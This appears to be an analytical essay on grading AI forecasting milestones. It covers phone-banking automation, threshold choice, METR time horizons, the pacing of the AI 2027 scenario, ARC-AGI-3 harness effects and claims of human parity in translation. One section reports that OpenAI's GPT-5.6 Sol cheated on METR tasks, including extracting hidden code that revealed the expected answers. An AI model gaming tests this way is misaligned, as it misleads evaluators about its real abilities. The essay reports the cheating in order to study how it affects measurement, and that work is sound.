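The second test, annoyance, is harder to define. Some callers dislike talking to any machine, however well it does the job. Researchers forecasting the automation of all tasks were told to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The phone-banking item has no such exception, so a caller's dislike of machines seems to count against the system. But a machine can answer immediately, while callers may wait on hold for 20 minutes to reach a human operator. If the grader includes waiting time, a mediocre voice system might annoy people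 less than excellent staff who take a long time to answer.

Satisfaction scores are also biased, because people who hang up in frustration may never reach the survey at the end of the call. A fair comparison would use a follow-up survey of a random sample of callers, including those who hung up and those whom the machine passed to a person.

Under the third test, a system can't qualify just by doing the ten most common jobs well. Ordering a card is a fixed procedure that a bank could automate with little AI. Helping a caller who can't find last year's tax statement because her late husband opened the account takes something closer to judgment. Human operators also pass some of these calls to specialists, so a grader should compare the machine's transfers with theirs rather than require it to make none.

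Banks and their suppliers hold nearly all of this data, so outsiders mostly see what those firms choose to release. A bank with a superb voice system might announce it to impress investors, or it might keep the figures from competitors or from staff who fear for their jobs. The lack of a published success is therefore weaker evidence that no system has succeeded here than it is in the Angry Birds contest, where the organisers report every result.

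### A bank may have other reasons to wait

A grader who requires ordinary service can also confuse what a machine can do with what a bank decides to buy. A bank might have a good voice system available and still keep its human operators, for reasons that don't show whether the system is as good as a person. The operators may be cheap because the bank has years left on a contract with an outside call centre. Its lawyers may be unsure how consumer law applies to advice from a machine. The bank will have to pay if the system sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, and its managers may prefer the arrangement they know.

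Brooks's own August 2026 essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, provides evidence for this objection. He estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, even though extra copies cost nothing to make. Some businesses wait to see how others get on, and some don't want to change how they work. Linux, a free operating system that began in 1991, was familiar to computer science graduate students within five years, he notes, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. A grader who waited for Microsoft to adopt Linux before deciding that it worked would have been about two decades late.

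In the same essay, he argues that getting something to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers. This supports the stricter standard, since a system that fails under a heavy load of varied calls isn't doing the job. To use both points, a grader has to distinguish delays caused by the technology from those caused by its buyers.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change the labour market slowly because firms must first build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. They describe these as speed limits between a new capability and its economic impact. This requires that the capability can exist before the impact, so their argument gives no reason to date the phone banking capability from the day most banks use it.

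The survey's wording also supports this. For phone banking, as for the other narrow tasks, respondents forecast only feasibility. The separate questions about automating all tasks and all occupations included the explicit instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Yet in the 2023 survey, the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, while the date for the same chance on every occupation was 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they mention the possibility that some people read the occupations question as requiring adoption despite the instruction.

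Survey designers can ask directly about everyday use. In 2017, MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy asked 140 people when human-machine conversation would be "routine" in customer service and retail. Its *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Survey Results* gives a median answer of 2023 and a mean of 2025. Other questions in the survey asked what would be technologically possible or feasible, such as a robot beating a ranked tennis player. Routine use is also different from the ordinary-service standard, because a company can routinely use a poor phone system just because it is cheap. Neither wide use nor slow adoption shows whether a machine matches a person.

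Narayanan has a better argument for looking at real service. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he says that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to learn them inside real organisations doing real tasks. If so, deployment is part of how developers build the capability, and a lab without access to a bank's calls might be unable to complete it, however strong its model. Cotra asks whether future systems might instead transfer what they learn from fields where data is easy to collect. If they can, a lab could prepare a system for unusual calls before any bank had used it.

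Capability is hard to separate fully from service in the phone banking milestone, because its wording mentions customers and their annoyance. Someone grading feasibility can ignore whether any bank would buy the system, but still has to judge how real callers would respond to it. A trial with real callers is therefore the best evidence under every rule, including those that don't require a bank to adopt the system.

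### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Early business customers of AI agents were often disappointed. In March 2025, the research firm CB Insights surveyed more than 40 of them and found problems with reliability, integration and security (Fortune, 2025). This is only modest evidence about phone banking, because the sample was small and not specific to banks, and developers have released several generations of models since. Integration problems may also result more from a company's old computer systems than from the AI.

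Princeton's reliability results are more useful because they separate structured from open-ended tasks. Ordering a replacement card is close to a structured task, and reliability on those has improved moderately. Unusual one-off requests are closer to open-ended tasks, where reliability has barely improved. If the same pattern holds for voice calls, a system could match human operators on most of a bank's calls and still fail the milestone's requirement on one-off tasks. However, Princeton's tracker doesn't measure bank calls, and we can't infer from low consistency on its benchmarks how human operators would score on the same tasks.

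Companies' own announcements need more care. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google hadn't clearly defined what counted as human intervention, said how many attempts the agents needed, or released the code or logs. The group still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck. A bank announcing that its voice system now handles most calls could leave the same gaps by not saying which calls those are, how often a person steps in, or how many customers ring back.

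News of a bank changing course would also be easy to misread. Suppose a bank lays off some of its telephone staff because a voice system has taken over their calls, then offers them their jobs back a month later. The system may have failed, the managers may have overestimated how many calls it would remove, or they may have given in to a union. The reversal would be good evidence that the bank wasn't ready to do without those people, but a grader would need the call records from before and after the change to learn whether the system was worse than they were.

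### The verdict in October 2026

None of the CB Insights survey, Princeton's benchmarks and Brooks's scorecard compares a voice system with a bank's operators on the same calls. A grader who counts only ordinary service should therefore keep grading the milestone "not achieved". To change that verdict, a bank would have to show that its system matched a comparable group of operators over months of normal traffic, including rare requests and bad days. The bank wouldn't have to replace all its staff, and other banks wouldn't have to do the same.

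The rule that somebody must have done the task and disclosed it gives the same verdict for now, but a smaller result could change that verdict. A lab and a bank could run one public trial, with a few thousand randomly assigned calls and a follow-up survey, after which the bank could go back to human operators. That would show that AI had done the task, even if it didn't show that the service would work reliably for a year.

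Under the 2016 definition, the milestone has more likely than not been achieved. The two tasks it gives as examples are simple, and spoken conversation has worked well enough to satisfy half of Brooks's test since early 2024. A leading lab would also have a year to connect a model to a bank's systems and train it on the bank's calls. The main doubt is whether a year would be enough to make the model dependable on unusual requests, since reliability on open-ended tasks has improved slowly.

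## Measuring degree of progress instead of dating a milestone

A bank's voice system that resolved 60% of calls last year and 75% this year has improved, but a grader who compares it with good human operators would mark phone banking "not achieved" in both years. Some forecasters would rather drop such verdicts and record how well AI does a task over time.

### The line decides the date

Imagine that a lab tests the best laundry-folding robot of each year on the same mixed basket and counts the garments it folds to a shop's standard. These figures are invented:

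| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded properly | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

Graders who accept every number in the table can still date the milestone to 2021, 2023 or 2026, depending on whether they require 50%, 80% or 95%. A forecast of 2023 was two years too late under the 50% threshold and three years too early under the 95% threshold.

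In this example the odds of success (garments folded properly divided by garments that were not) double every year. When odds grow at a steady rate, the gap between two lines is:

years between lines = D × log₂(odds at higher line / odds at lower line)

D is the number of years the odds take to double. Going from a 50% success rate to 95% raises the odds from 1 to 19, which is about 4.25 doublings. That takes more than four years for this robot, but only about 13 months for a skill whose odds double every three months. The choice of threshold therefore matters most for skills that improve slowly.

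A system's skill also varies within a task. The 2023 robot would score 80% if shirts and towels made up four-fifths of the basket and it folded 95% of them and 20% of everything else. A hotel that mostly washes towels might say the robot can fold laundry, while a family with a pile of fitted sheets would say it can't. Separate scores for towels and sheets would be more useful to both than a single date.

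A first success can also be a fluke. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay in the AI newsletter Second Thoughts, gives the example of a 1984 book by a program called Racter. Its 120 pages of stories, poems and aphorisms would probably never have found a publisher if a person had written them. Yet 1984 would have to count as the date of the first published fiction by a machine, nearly four decades before ChatGPT. If someone had instead measured how often readers preferred a program's stories to those of an average author, Racter would presumably have scored close to zero.

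### Forecasting a score

One alternative is to forecast a number that somebody will publish anyway. The website AI Digest asked people to predict the best AI scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest. Most of the 421 forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of them all expected HLMI by 2030, so they were not a random sample of experts.

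| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 55.0% (71.7% after OpenAI's o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

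On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts, so a score can exceed 1.

A yes-or-no question would have recorded much less. If AI Digest had asked whether any model would reach 80% on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, both answers would have been yes, and they would not have shown that the forecasters overestimated the software score by 7 points and underestimated the hacking score by 20.

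The Cybench error arose because many respondents expected labs to avoid reporting high scores, since a model that hacks well attracts scrutiny. Forecasting a published score means predicting what labs will disclose as well as what they can build, so the dispute over whether to judge feasibility or public achievement also applies to this method.

AI Digest also asked some yes-or-no questions, including whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. That question could not be resolved because OpenAI removed the category. Real-world figures were harder to predict than most benchmark scores. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

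### Measuring in hours of human work

METR's time horizon is measured in task length, so in principle it has no ceiling, unlike most benchmark scores, which stop at 100%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, measures how consistently the model finishes each one, and calculates the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR also reports a horizon at 80% success.

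A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. If a model's odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length, and it completes 12-hour tasks half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 at 12 hours, 2 to 1 at six hours and 4 to 1 at three hours. Odds of 4 to 1 mean 80% success, so its 80% horizon is three hours. It would reach 95% success only on tasks that take people less than 40 minutes. The choice of success threshold matters as much here as it does for the laundry robot, but readers can see which threshold METR used.

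People can also use a measure like this to check a long-range forecast before its deadline. In the spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave even odds that a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added during the survey, had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at about four months. If that rate held, the horizon would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours in roughly six months, and the experts' median forecast of 2030 would be several years too late.

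### Grading the pace of a scenario

In April 2025 a group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI automates coding and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. The story includes many dated figures. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that real-world progress on the quantitative measures has run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

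A pace of 100% means that events are on schedule, and 50% means that they are moving half as fast. For a single measure, this amounts to:

pace = time the scenario allowed for the observed progress / time it actually took

If a score rises from 40% to 60% in six months in a scenario, but real systems take nine months, real progress is at 6/9, or 67%, of the predicted pace. When the real value falls between two predicted values, the grader must also assume how the predicted score moves between them.

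The measured degree of progress depends on the starting point. AI Digest's forecasters expected the SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88%, and it reached 80.9%. The actual gain was 78% of the predicted gain if measured from the original baseline of 55.0%, but 56% if measured from o3's 71.7%.

The same problem affected the AI Futures Project's figure for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Uplift had grown during 2025, but little of that growth showed when measured from the old baseline. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers said this revision was the main reason the pace figure for uplift was as low as 17%.

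The graders must then decide how to combine the measures. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. When the AI Futures Project averaged by category, so that computing power counted once, it got 58% to 66%. When it weighted each prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. It preferred the category figures because it considers computing power less informative about AI capabilities than direct measures. This choice is reasonable, but it lowers the headline figure by at least nine points.

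Even deciding what the scenario had predicted took some judgement. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error. A grader should use 0.66 to score the published forecast. The 1.04 figure is more useful for judging whether the underlying model describes the world well.

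When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, it got between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method, and used 75% to project when AI would automate coding. But it had dropped some older predictions. Removing a badly missed forecast for SWE-bench Verified would raise the average, while removing forecasts about computing power, which were mostly on pace, would tend to lower it. Measuring how much of the rise came from faster progress would require grading the same predictions at both dates.

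The group also doubted its measure of public concern about AI, which had produced its biggest error. The survey it used showed no increase in concern, although AI seemed to the group much more prominent than a year before. Some parts of the scenario had no number to compare. In one passage, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects. The group had to judge whether this had happened, and thought it had not.

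A single pace is also a poor guide to what comes next. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, reported a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On that basis, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of AI 2027. Three months earlier, the August grading had put overall progress behind schedule, but the two results concern different quantities, so they could both be right. The blogger thezvi complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasters shouldn't be so sensitive to the exact points on a graph of capabilities.

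### Continuous measures need rules too

METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a horizon can depend on a scoring rule. METR (2026) counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

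| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

With a doubling time of four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about a year and a half, which is as long as the gap between the proposed dates in many disputes over a milestone. Even under the usual rule, the upper end of the interval is eight times the lower end, which corresponds to a year of progress.

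None of the rules is obviously right. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. When METR left such attempts out, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Leaving them out will also overstate the model's ability if models cheat mainly on tasks that are too hard for them.

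METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Instead, it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This was an expert judgement, much like a verdict on a milestone.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% under one test set-up and 99.9% under another.

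The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it retains between turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for this purpose. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort and published 12 scores, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort level, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

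OpenAI had found the same effect in its previous model, Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the two settings kept Sol's reasoning and condensed its conversations. But when Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the difference in harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

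ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result because the Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A grader asked whether AI had "solved" ARC-AGI-3 would still have to choose which result to use.

### When the test stops standing for the task

After a score of 99.9%, ARC-AGI-3 can't show much further improvement under that harness. METR has a similar problem, since it considers 270 hours well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. Harder tests are expensive to build. As Second Thoughts points out, each measurement of how long people need for a month-long task requires paying someone for a month of work, and once the tasks are public, their solutions may leak into training data.

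Even past results can change. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which increased the forecasters' error from about 6 points to almost 13. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thought stronger models might have done better if tested.

More fundamentally, the test may be easier than the task people care about. GPT-4 passed the bar exam without the memory or reliability that a lawyer needs. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems have clear feedback and few things happening at once, unlike real AI research on millions of lines of code. A high score on such tests is also weak evidence that a system will work reliably in real use.

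Second Thoughts considers using real work instead, by measuring the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI can handle. But once AI can handle a kind of request, people will use it to clear the backlog, leaving only harder requests, so the score could stay near zero while AI improved enormously.

Sometimes people also need a threshold because they have a decision to make. The AI Futures Project wants to know when AI will be good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To predict this from METR's data, Kokotajlo had to estimate the 80% time horizon such an AI would need. In April 2026 he cut that required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, this change alone moves the forecast more than six months earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo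 and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, later conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### Why defenders still prefer a scale

Defenders of continuous measures can reply that a yes-or-no verdict has the same problems and makes them harder to see. If the milestone had been completing 40-hour software tasks half the time, the grader would still have had to decide how to treat Sol's cheating, because the estimate falls short under METR's usual rule and passes under the other two. Readers who saw only "achieved" would not see that decision, whereas readers who disagree with METR's usual rule can use one of METR's other figures.

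A scale can also be useful when people disagree about the absolute level of its scores. Sol and Astra faced the same conditions on the Standard harness, so the gain between them is informative even if neither score shows what the models can do with better software around them. The same applies to METR's horizon as long as METR treats cheating consistently and models don't cheat at very different rates. Sol's rate was very different from other models', which is why its result was so hard to place on the trend.

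This reply is convincing for tasks that someone can test repeatedly, such as coding, folding laundry or answering bank calls. It is less convincing for a milestone that consists of one event, such as beating the world's best players. It also doesn't help with forecasts about tasks that nobody measured regularly, and the 2016 researchers forecast when tasks would become feasible rather than AI's score each year.

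Where yearly measurements exist, a grader can publish the date the system crossed each of several thresholds, and a scorer can compare each date with the forecaster's full range of probabilities. For the invented laundry robot, the entry would be 2021 at 50%, 2023 at 80% and 2026 at 95%. A reader who cares about a shop's everyday service could then use the 2026 date without regrading the robot.

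## What "as well as a human" means: translation and transcription

"As well as a human" is a less definite standard than requiring a robot to fold 95% of garments properly, because people differ in skill and there are several ways to compare them with a machine. On the 2016 list, AI had to translate about as well as someone fluent in both languages who has no skill as a translator, and to do so for most popular languages and most kinds of text. Researchers' median forecasts gave AI a 10% chance of meeting this standard by 2019, a 50% chance by 2023 and a 90% chance by 2031.

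### What the wording leaves open

The human standard is modest, since the machine doesn't have to match a professional. But "fluent" covers both someone who grew up speaking two languages at home and someone who learned one of them at university, and their translations may differ a lot. The wording also sets no time limit and doesn't specify whether the person may use a dictionary.

It is also hard to find people who translate without a machine's help. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reports that crowd workers often run a text through an online translator, with or without correcting the result. A grader who hires bilingual people over the internet may therefore end up comparing the AI system with another machine translator.

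The grader then needs a list of text types and languages to define "most", since a system may translate news well but song lyrics badly. The choice of judges also matters, because professional translators notice more than bilingual amateurs do, and readers who know only the target language can't tell when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning. The judges might score each translation by itself, choose the better of two, or mark every error, and these methods can produce different winners.

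The last choice is whether to compare averages or failures. Suppose a human translates 100 sentences and scores 90 out of 100 on each. A machine scores 92 on 98 of them and 0 on the other two, where it dropped the word "not". The machine's average is slightly higher. Most people would be happy with either for restaurant reviews, but nobody should use the machine for medicine instructions.

### Microsoft's claim of 2018

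Claims that machines had caught up began almost as soon as the 2016 survey was over. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) quotes a Google team's 2016 claim that its system approached "the accuracy achieved by average bilingual human translators" on some test sets. That is close to the survey's standard, so a grader who accepted the claim could have dated the milestone to the year of the forecast.

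Hassan and his colleagues at Microsoft went further in March 2018 and claimed parity with professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human raters' scores for a machine's translations and their scores for human translations of the same text.

Microsoft used a test set of Chinese news, for translation into English, from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest on unseen material. It commissioned a new human translation from a vendor and told the translators not to use online translation engines. Bilingual crowd workers then saw one Chinese sentence and one English version at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Microsoft included deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters.

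The best Microsoft system averaged 69.0 and the human translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings of each. The system also significantly beat WMT's original human translation, which scored 62.1 and had known errors. Hassan and colleagues described this as exceeding the quality of crowd-sourced, non-professional translation. This second result may be more important for the 2016 milestone, which also compares the AI with a non-professional.

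"Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation" did not use parity to mean that the system made no mistakes. A check of 500 of the system's sentences found wrong words in 7.6% and missing words in 5.5%. The paper also did not claim that the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text.

The headline scores, 69.0 for the best system and 68.5 for the human translation, came from one random sample of sentences, which nearly the same group of raters scored three times. Microsoft also ran the test on three other samples, and the human translation beat the best system on all three, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these gaps was statistically significant, and if the two were equally good, the human translation would still win all three one time in eight. But a reader who saw only the headline scores would not know that the human translation did better on three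 of the four samples.

### Two teams run the comparison again

Microsoft published its translations and ratings, and later in 2018 two teams of academics used them to repeat the comparison under different conditions.

Läubli and his colleagues recruited professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience. The translators chose between the human and machine versions of isolated sentences and of whole articles, in either order. Four saw the Chinese text and judged which version conveyed its meaning better, while four others saw only the English and judged which was better written.

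Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, pointed to a flaw in the test set. Only half of its 2,001 Chinese sentences were originally written in Chinese. The other half were English news that WMT had paid people to translate into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was turning them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and by one measure the vocabulary of the sentences that began in Chinese was 13% more varied. Toral's team had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers rank the translations, showing them the sentences in order with the neighbouring ones visible.

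All the results in the table are for the same Microsoft system and the same human translation. Hassan and colleagues report average ratings, Läubli and colleagues report votes with ties left out, and Toral and colleagues report skill ratings calculated from rankings, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Raters | What they judged | Human | Machine | Human significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
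| Crowd workers (Hassan and colleagues) | Isolated sentences, about half originally English | 68.5 | 69.0 | No |
| Professionals (Läubli and colleagues) | Meaning, isolated sentences | 86 | 103 | No |
| Professionals | Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 | Yes |
| Professionals | English style, isolated sentences | 106 | 66 | Yes |
| Professionals | English style, whole articles | 99 | 44 | Yes |
| Bilingual researchers (Toral and colleagues) | Sentences in order, originally Chinese | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |
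| Professionals | Sentences in order, originally Chinese | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Researchers and professionals | Sentences in order, originally English | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |

Anyone who wanted to declare parity, or deny it, could do so by choosing the right row.

Context clearly affected how the professionals judged meaning. When they had a preference, they chose the human version for 46% of isolated sentences and 58% of whole articles. If the votes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 75. For example, in a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine gave it three different names, one of which included the word "Twitter". Someone who read the sentences separately could have accepted some of these names. Microsoft's system translated each sentence by itself, so it had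 no way to keep the name consistent.

The original language of the text affected even the scores given by Microsoft's own crowd workers. When Toral and colleagues reanalyzed those scores, they found that the human translation led by about five points on sentences first written in Chinese but had no lead on sentences first written in English.

The evidence about raters' expertise is weaker. The professionals saw a bigger gap than the researchers did and agreed with each other more often (a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But there were only two professionals, and one was a native English speaker, while all three researchers were native Chinese speakers, so some of the difference may come from better English rather than expertise. Even a kappa of 0.25 is low. Experts who compare two good translations often disagree about which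 is better.

Microsoft's system did tie with a human when bilingual crowd workers scored isolated sentences from that test set. Neither team showed that Hassan and colleagues were wrong under their own definition, as Läubli and colleagues acknowledged. The re-runs showed that the tie did not extend to the work translators are paid for, which is usually translating whole documents originally written in the source language.

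### Why "no significant difference" is not "equal"

Microsoft's definition has another weakness, even with ideal texts and raters. A test can show no difference because none exists or because the test is too small to detect one.

Suppose readers prefer a human's translations to a machine's in 60% of pairs. A researcher shows them 50 pairs and uses a sign test, which counts the votes for each side. At the usual 5% level, the result is significant only if one side wins at least 33 pairs. The human will win 30 on average and will reach 33 only about 24% of the time. So about three times in four, the researcher would find "no significant difference" and could announce human parity for a machine that is worse. With 200 pairs, the researcher would miss the difference only about one time in five, so this definition makes parity easier to claim from a small study than from a large one.

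A grader can avoid this by deciding in advance how much worse the machine may be and still count as being "as good as" the human. Let p be the share of pairs in which raters prefer the human version, and suppose the grader will tolerate anything up to 55%. The machine passes only if the data rule out a higher figure:

p̂ + 1.645 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n) < 0.55

Here p̂ is the share observed in the test, n is the number of pairs, and 1.645 gives a one-sided test at the 5% level. A small study now makes it harder for the machine to pass. A 25–25 tie gives 0.62, which fails, and a tie passes only when there are at least about 270 pairs.

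Applying the same formula to Läubli and colleagues' votes on meaning gives 0.51 for isolated sentences, so the machine passes, and 0.65 for whole articles, so it fails. Both figures are a little less precise than the formula implies, because a few raters cast all the votes. On isolated sentences, then, the machine conveyed the meaning about as well as a human, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference.

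The main problem with Microsoft's study was that raters who lack context or miss subtle errors give similar scores to translations of different quality. The study was not especially small, and collecting thousands more ratings from such raters would not fix this.

### Professional references since 2022

Language models can now translate a whole document at once, which removes the most obvious reason machine translation lost to human translation in 2018. In WMT's 2025 contest, GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material this way and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, although some other models still had to translate much of it paragraph by paragraph.

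*REBEAL* (2026) compares the WMT contest's human reference translations with the systems in campaigns where annotators marked individual errors. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but references ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth in the 2024 campaigns.

The 2025 round is the broadest recent comparison. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that fixes the main faults of the 2018 test. All the source texts were originally written in the source language, and professional annotators rated the translations, seeing each passage within its document. The organisers also chose news, social media posts and speech that they expected machines to find difficult. They used automatic scores to decide which of the 60 systems the annotators would rate.

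WMT groups translations into clusters, so that everything in a higher cluster is significantly better than everything below it. The human reference was in the top cluster for only six of 15 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues list its position for 13 pairs:

| Cluster of the human reference | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| First | English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese |
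| Second | English to Ukrainian and Chinese; Czech to German and Ukrainian |
| Third | English to Czech and Russian |
| Fourth | English to Serbian |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest system overall and beat the other models in 14 language pairs. But the human reference scored 20 points higher than Gemini on a 100-point scale for translation into Icelandic, and was also alone in the top cluster for Japanese. The same model could therefore beat a professional in one language and lose badly in another, in the same month and on the same English texts.

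Some of this variation may come from the human translations. A different sponsor paid for each language pair, so several translation agencies did the work, and Kocmi and colleagues accept that their quality may have varied. The Russian reference also did poorly on automatic checks, which suggests that the agency translated badly as much as that machines are unusually good at Russian. *REBEAL* reports that annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of a reference's segments, depending on the language pair. But sometimes the humans had an advantage. For Czech speech, someone had corrected the automatic transcript against the video before the translators started, while the competing systems received only the uncorrected transcript and the video.

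Using automatic scoring instead of human annotators would also have changed the result. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human annotators ranked it considerably lower. A grader should be wary of any claim of human parity based on automatic scores.

The comparison with humans may soon be harder to repeat. WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations for its 2026 round would be machine output that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed. *In the Blind* (2026), which explains how such references were picked, reports that people had corrected 1% of them. References like these can help rank systems, but they can't show whether any system translates as well as an unaided person.

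### What the graders of 2023 went on

Alexander and Levermore graded the milestone in early 2023, before any of the recent results existed, and neither relied on a formal test. Alexander tried a few translations with ChatGPT and planned to count the milestone as achieved. After an exchange with Levermore, who had marked it false, Alexander published a table that marked it with a cross.

Levermore called his own evidence questionable. He had asked three friends, two of whom were fluent in two languages but had no skill in translation, as the milestone specifies. The third had taken a university course in it. All three thought they were better than AI at translating web pages, though they found AI good enough for most uses. He also cited the English edition of the French newspaper *Le Monde*, for which agencies translated articles using an AI tool and native English speakers then edited them.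 He knew of an organisation that still paid bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese, but allowed that it might just have been slow to change.

His friends were at least the right kind of people to compare with AI, unlike the professionals in most parity studies. But they were judging their own translations against the AI's, and they knew which were theirs. *Le Monde*'s practice shows that AI output wasn't ready to print in a national newspaper, but an unskilled bilingual's translation wouldn't be ready either, so the editing is weak evidence about this milestone. Alexander's quick trials covered only a few passages, which can show that a system is impressive but not that it's good at most kinds of text in most popular languages. Another reader of Levermore's post found that AI usually translated between English and Italian better than he did, though it struggled with idioms.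 His report is useful, but it covers only one person and one language pair.

A proper trial would not have been expensive. Levermore could have asked a dozen bilingual people to translate a page or two each from several kinds of text, had ChatGPT translate the same pages, and asked other bilinguals to choose the better translation without knowing which was ChatGPT's. By the earlier arithmetic, about 200 choices would probably be enough to detect a 60–40 preference. He would have needed that many for each language to judge the claim about "most popular languages".

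### Three bars and three dates for translation

The same evidence supports different verdicts once the bar is explicit.

| Human bar | Coverage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent but unskilled bilingual, average quality | Most text types and popular languages | Achieved, 2024 |
| Agency professional, average quality | Most language pairs in WMT's 2025 round | Achieved, 2025 |
| Good professional, with no more serious errors | Every major language | Not achieved |

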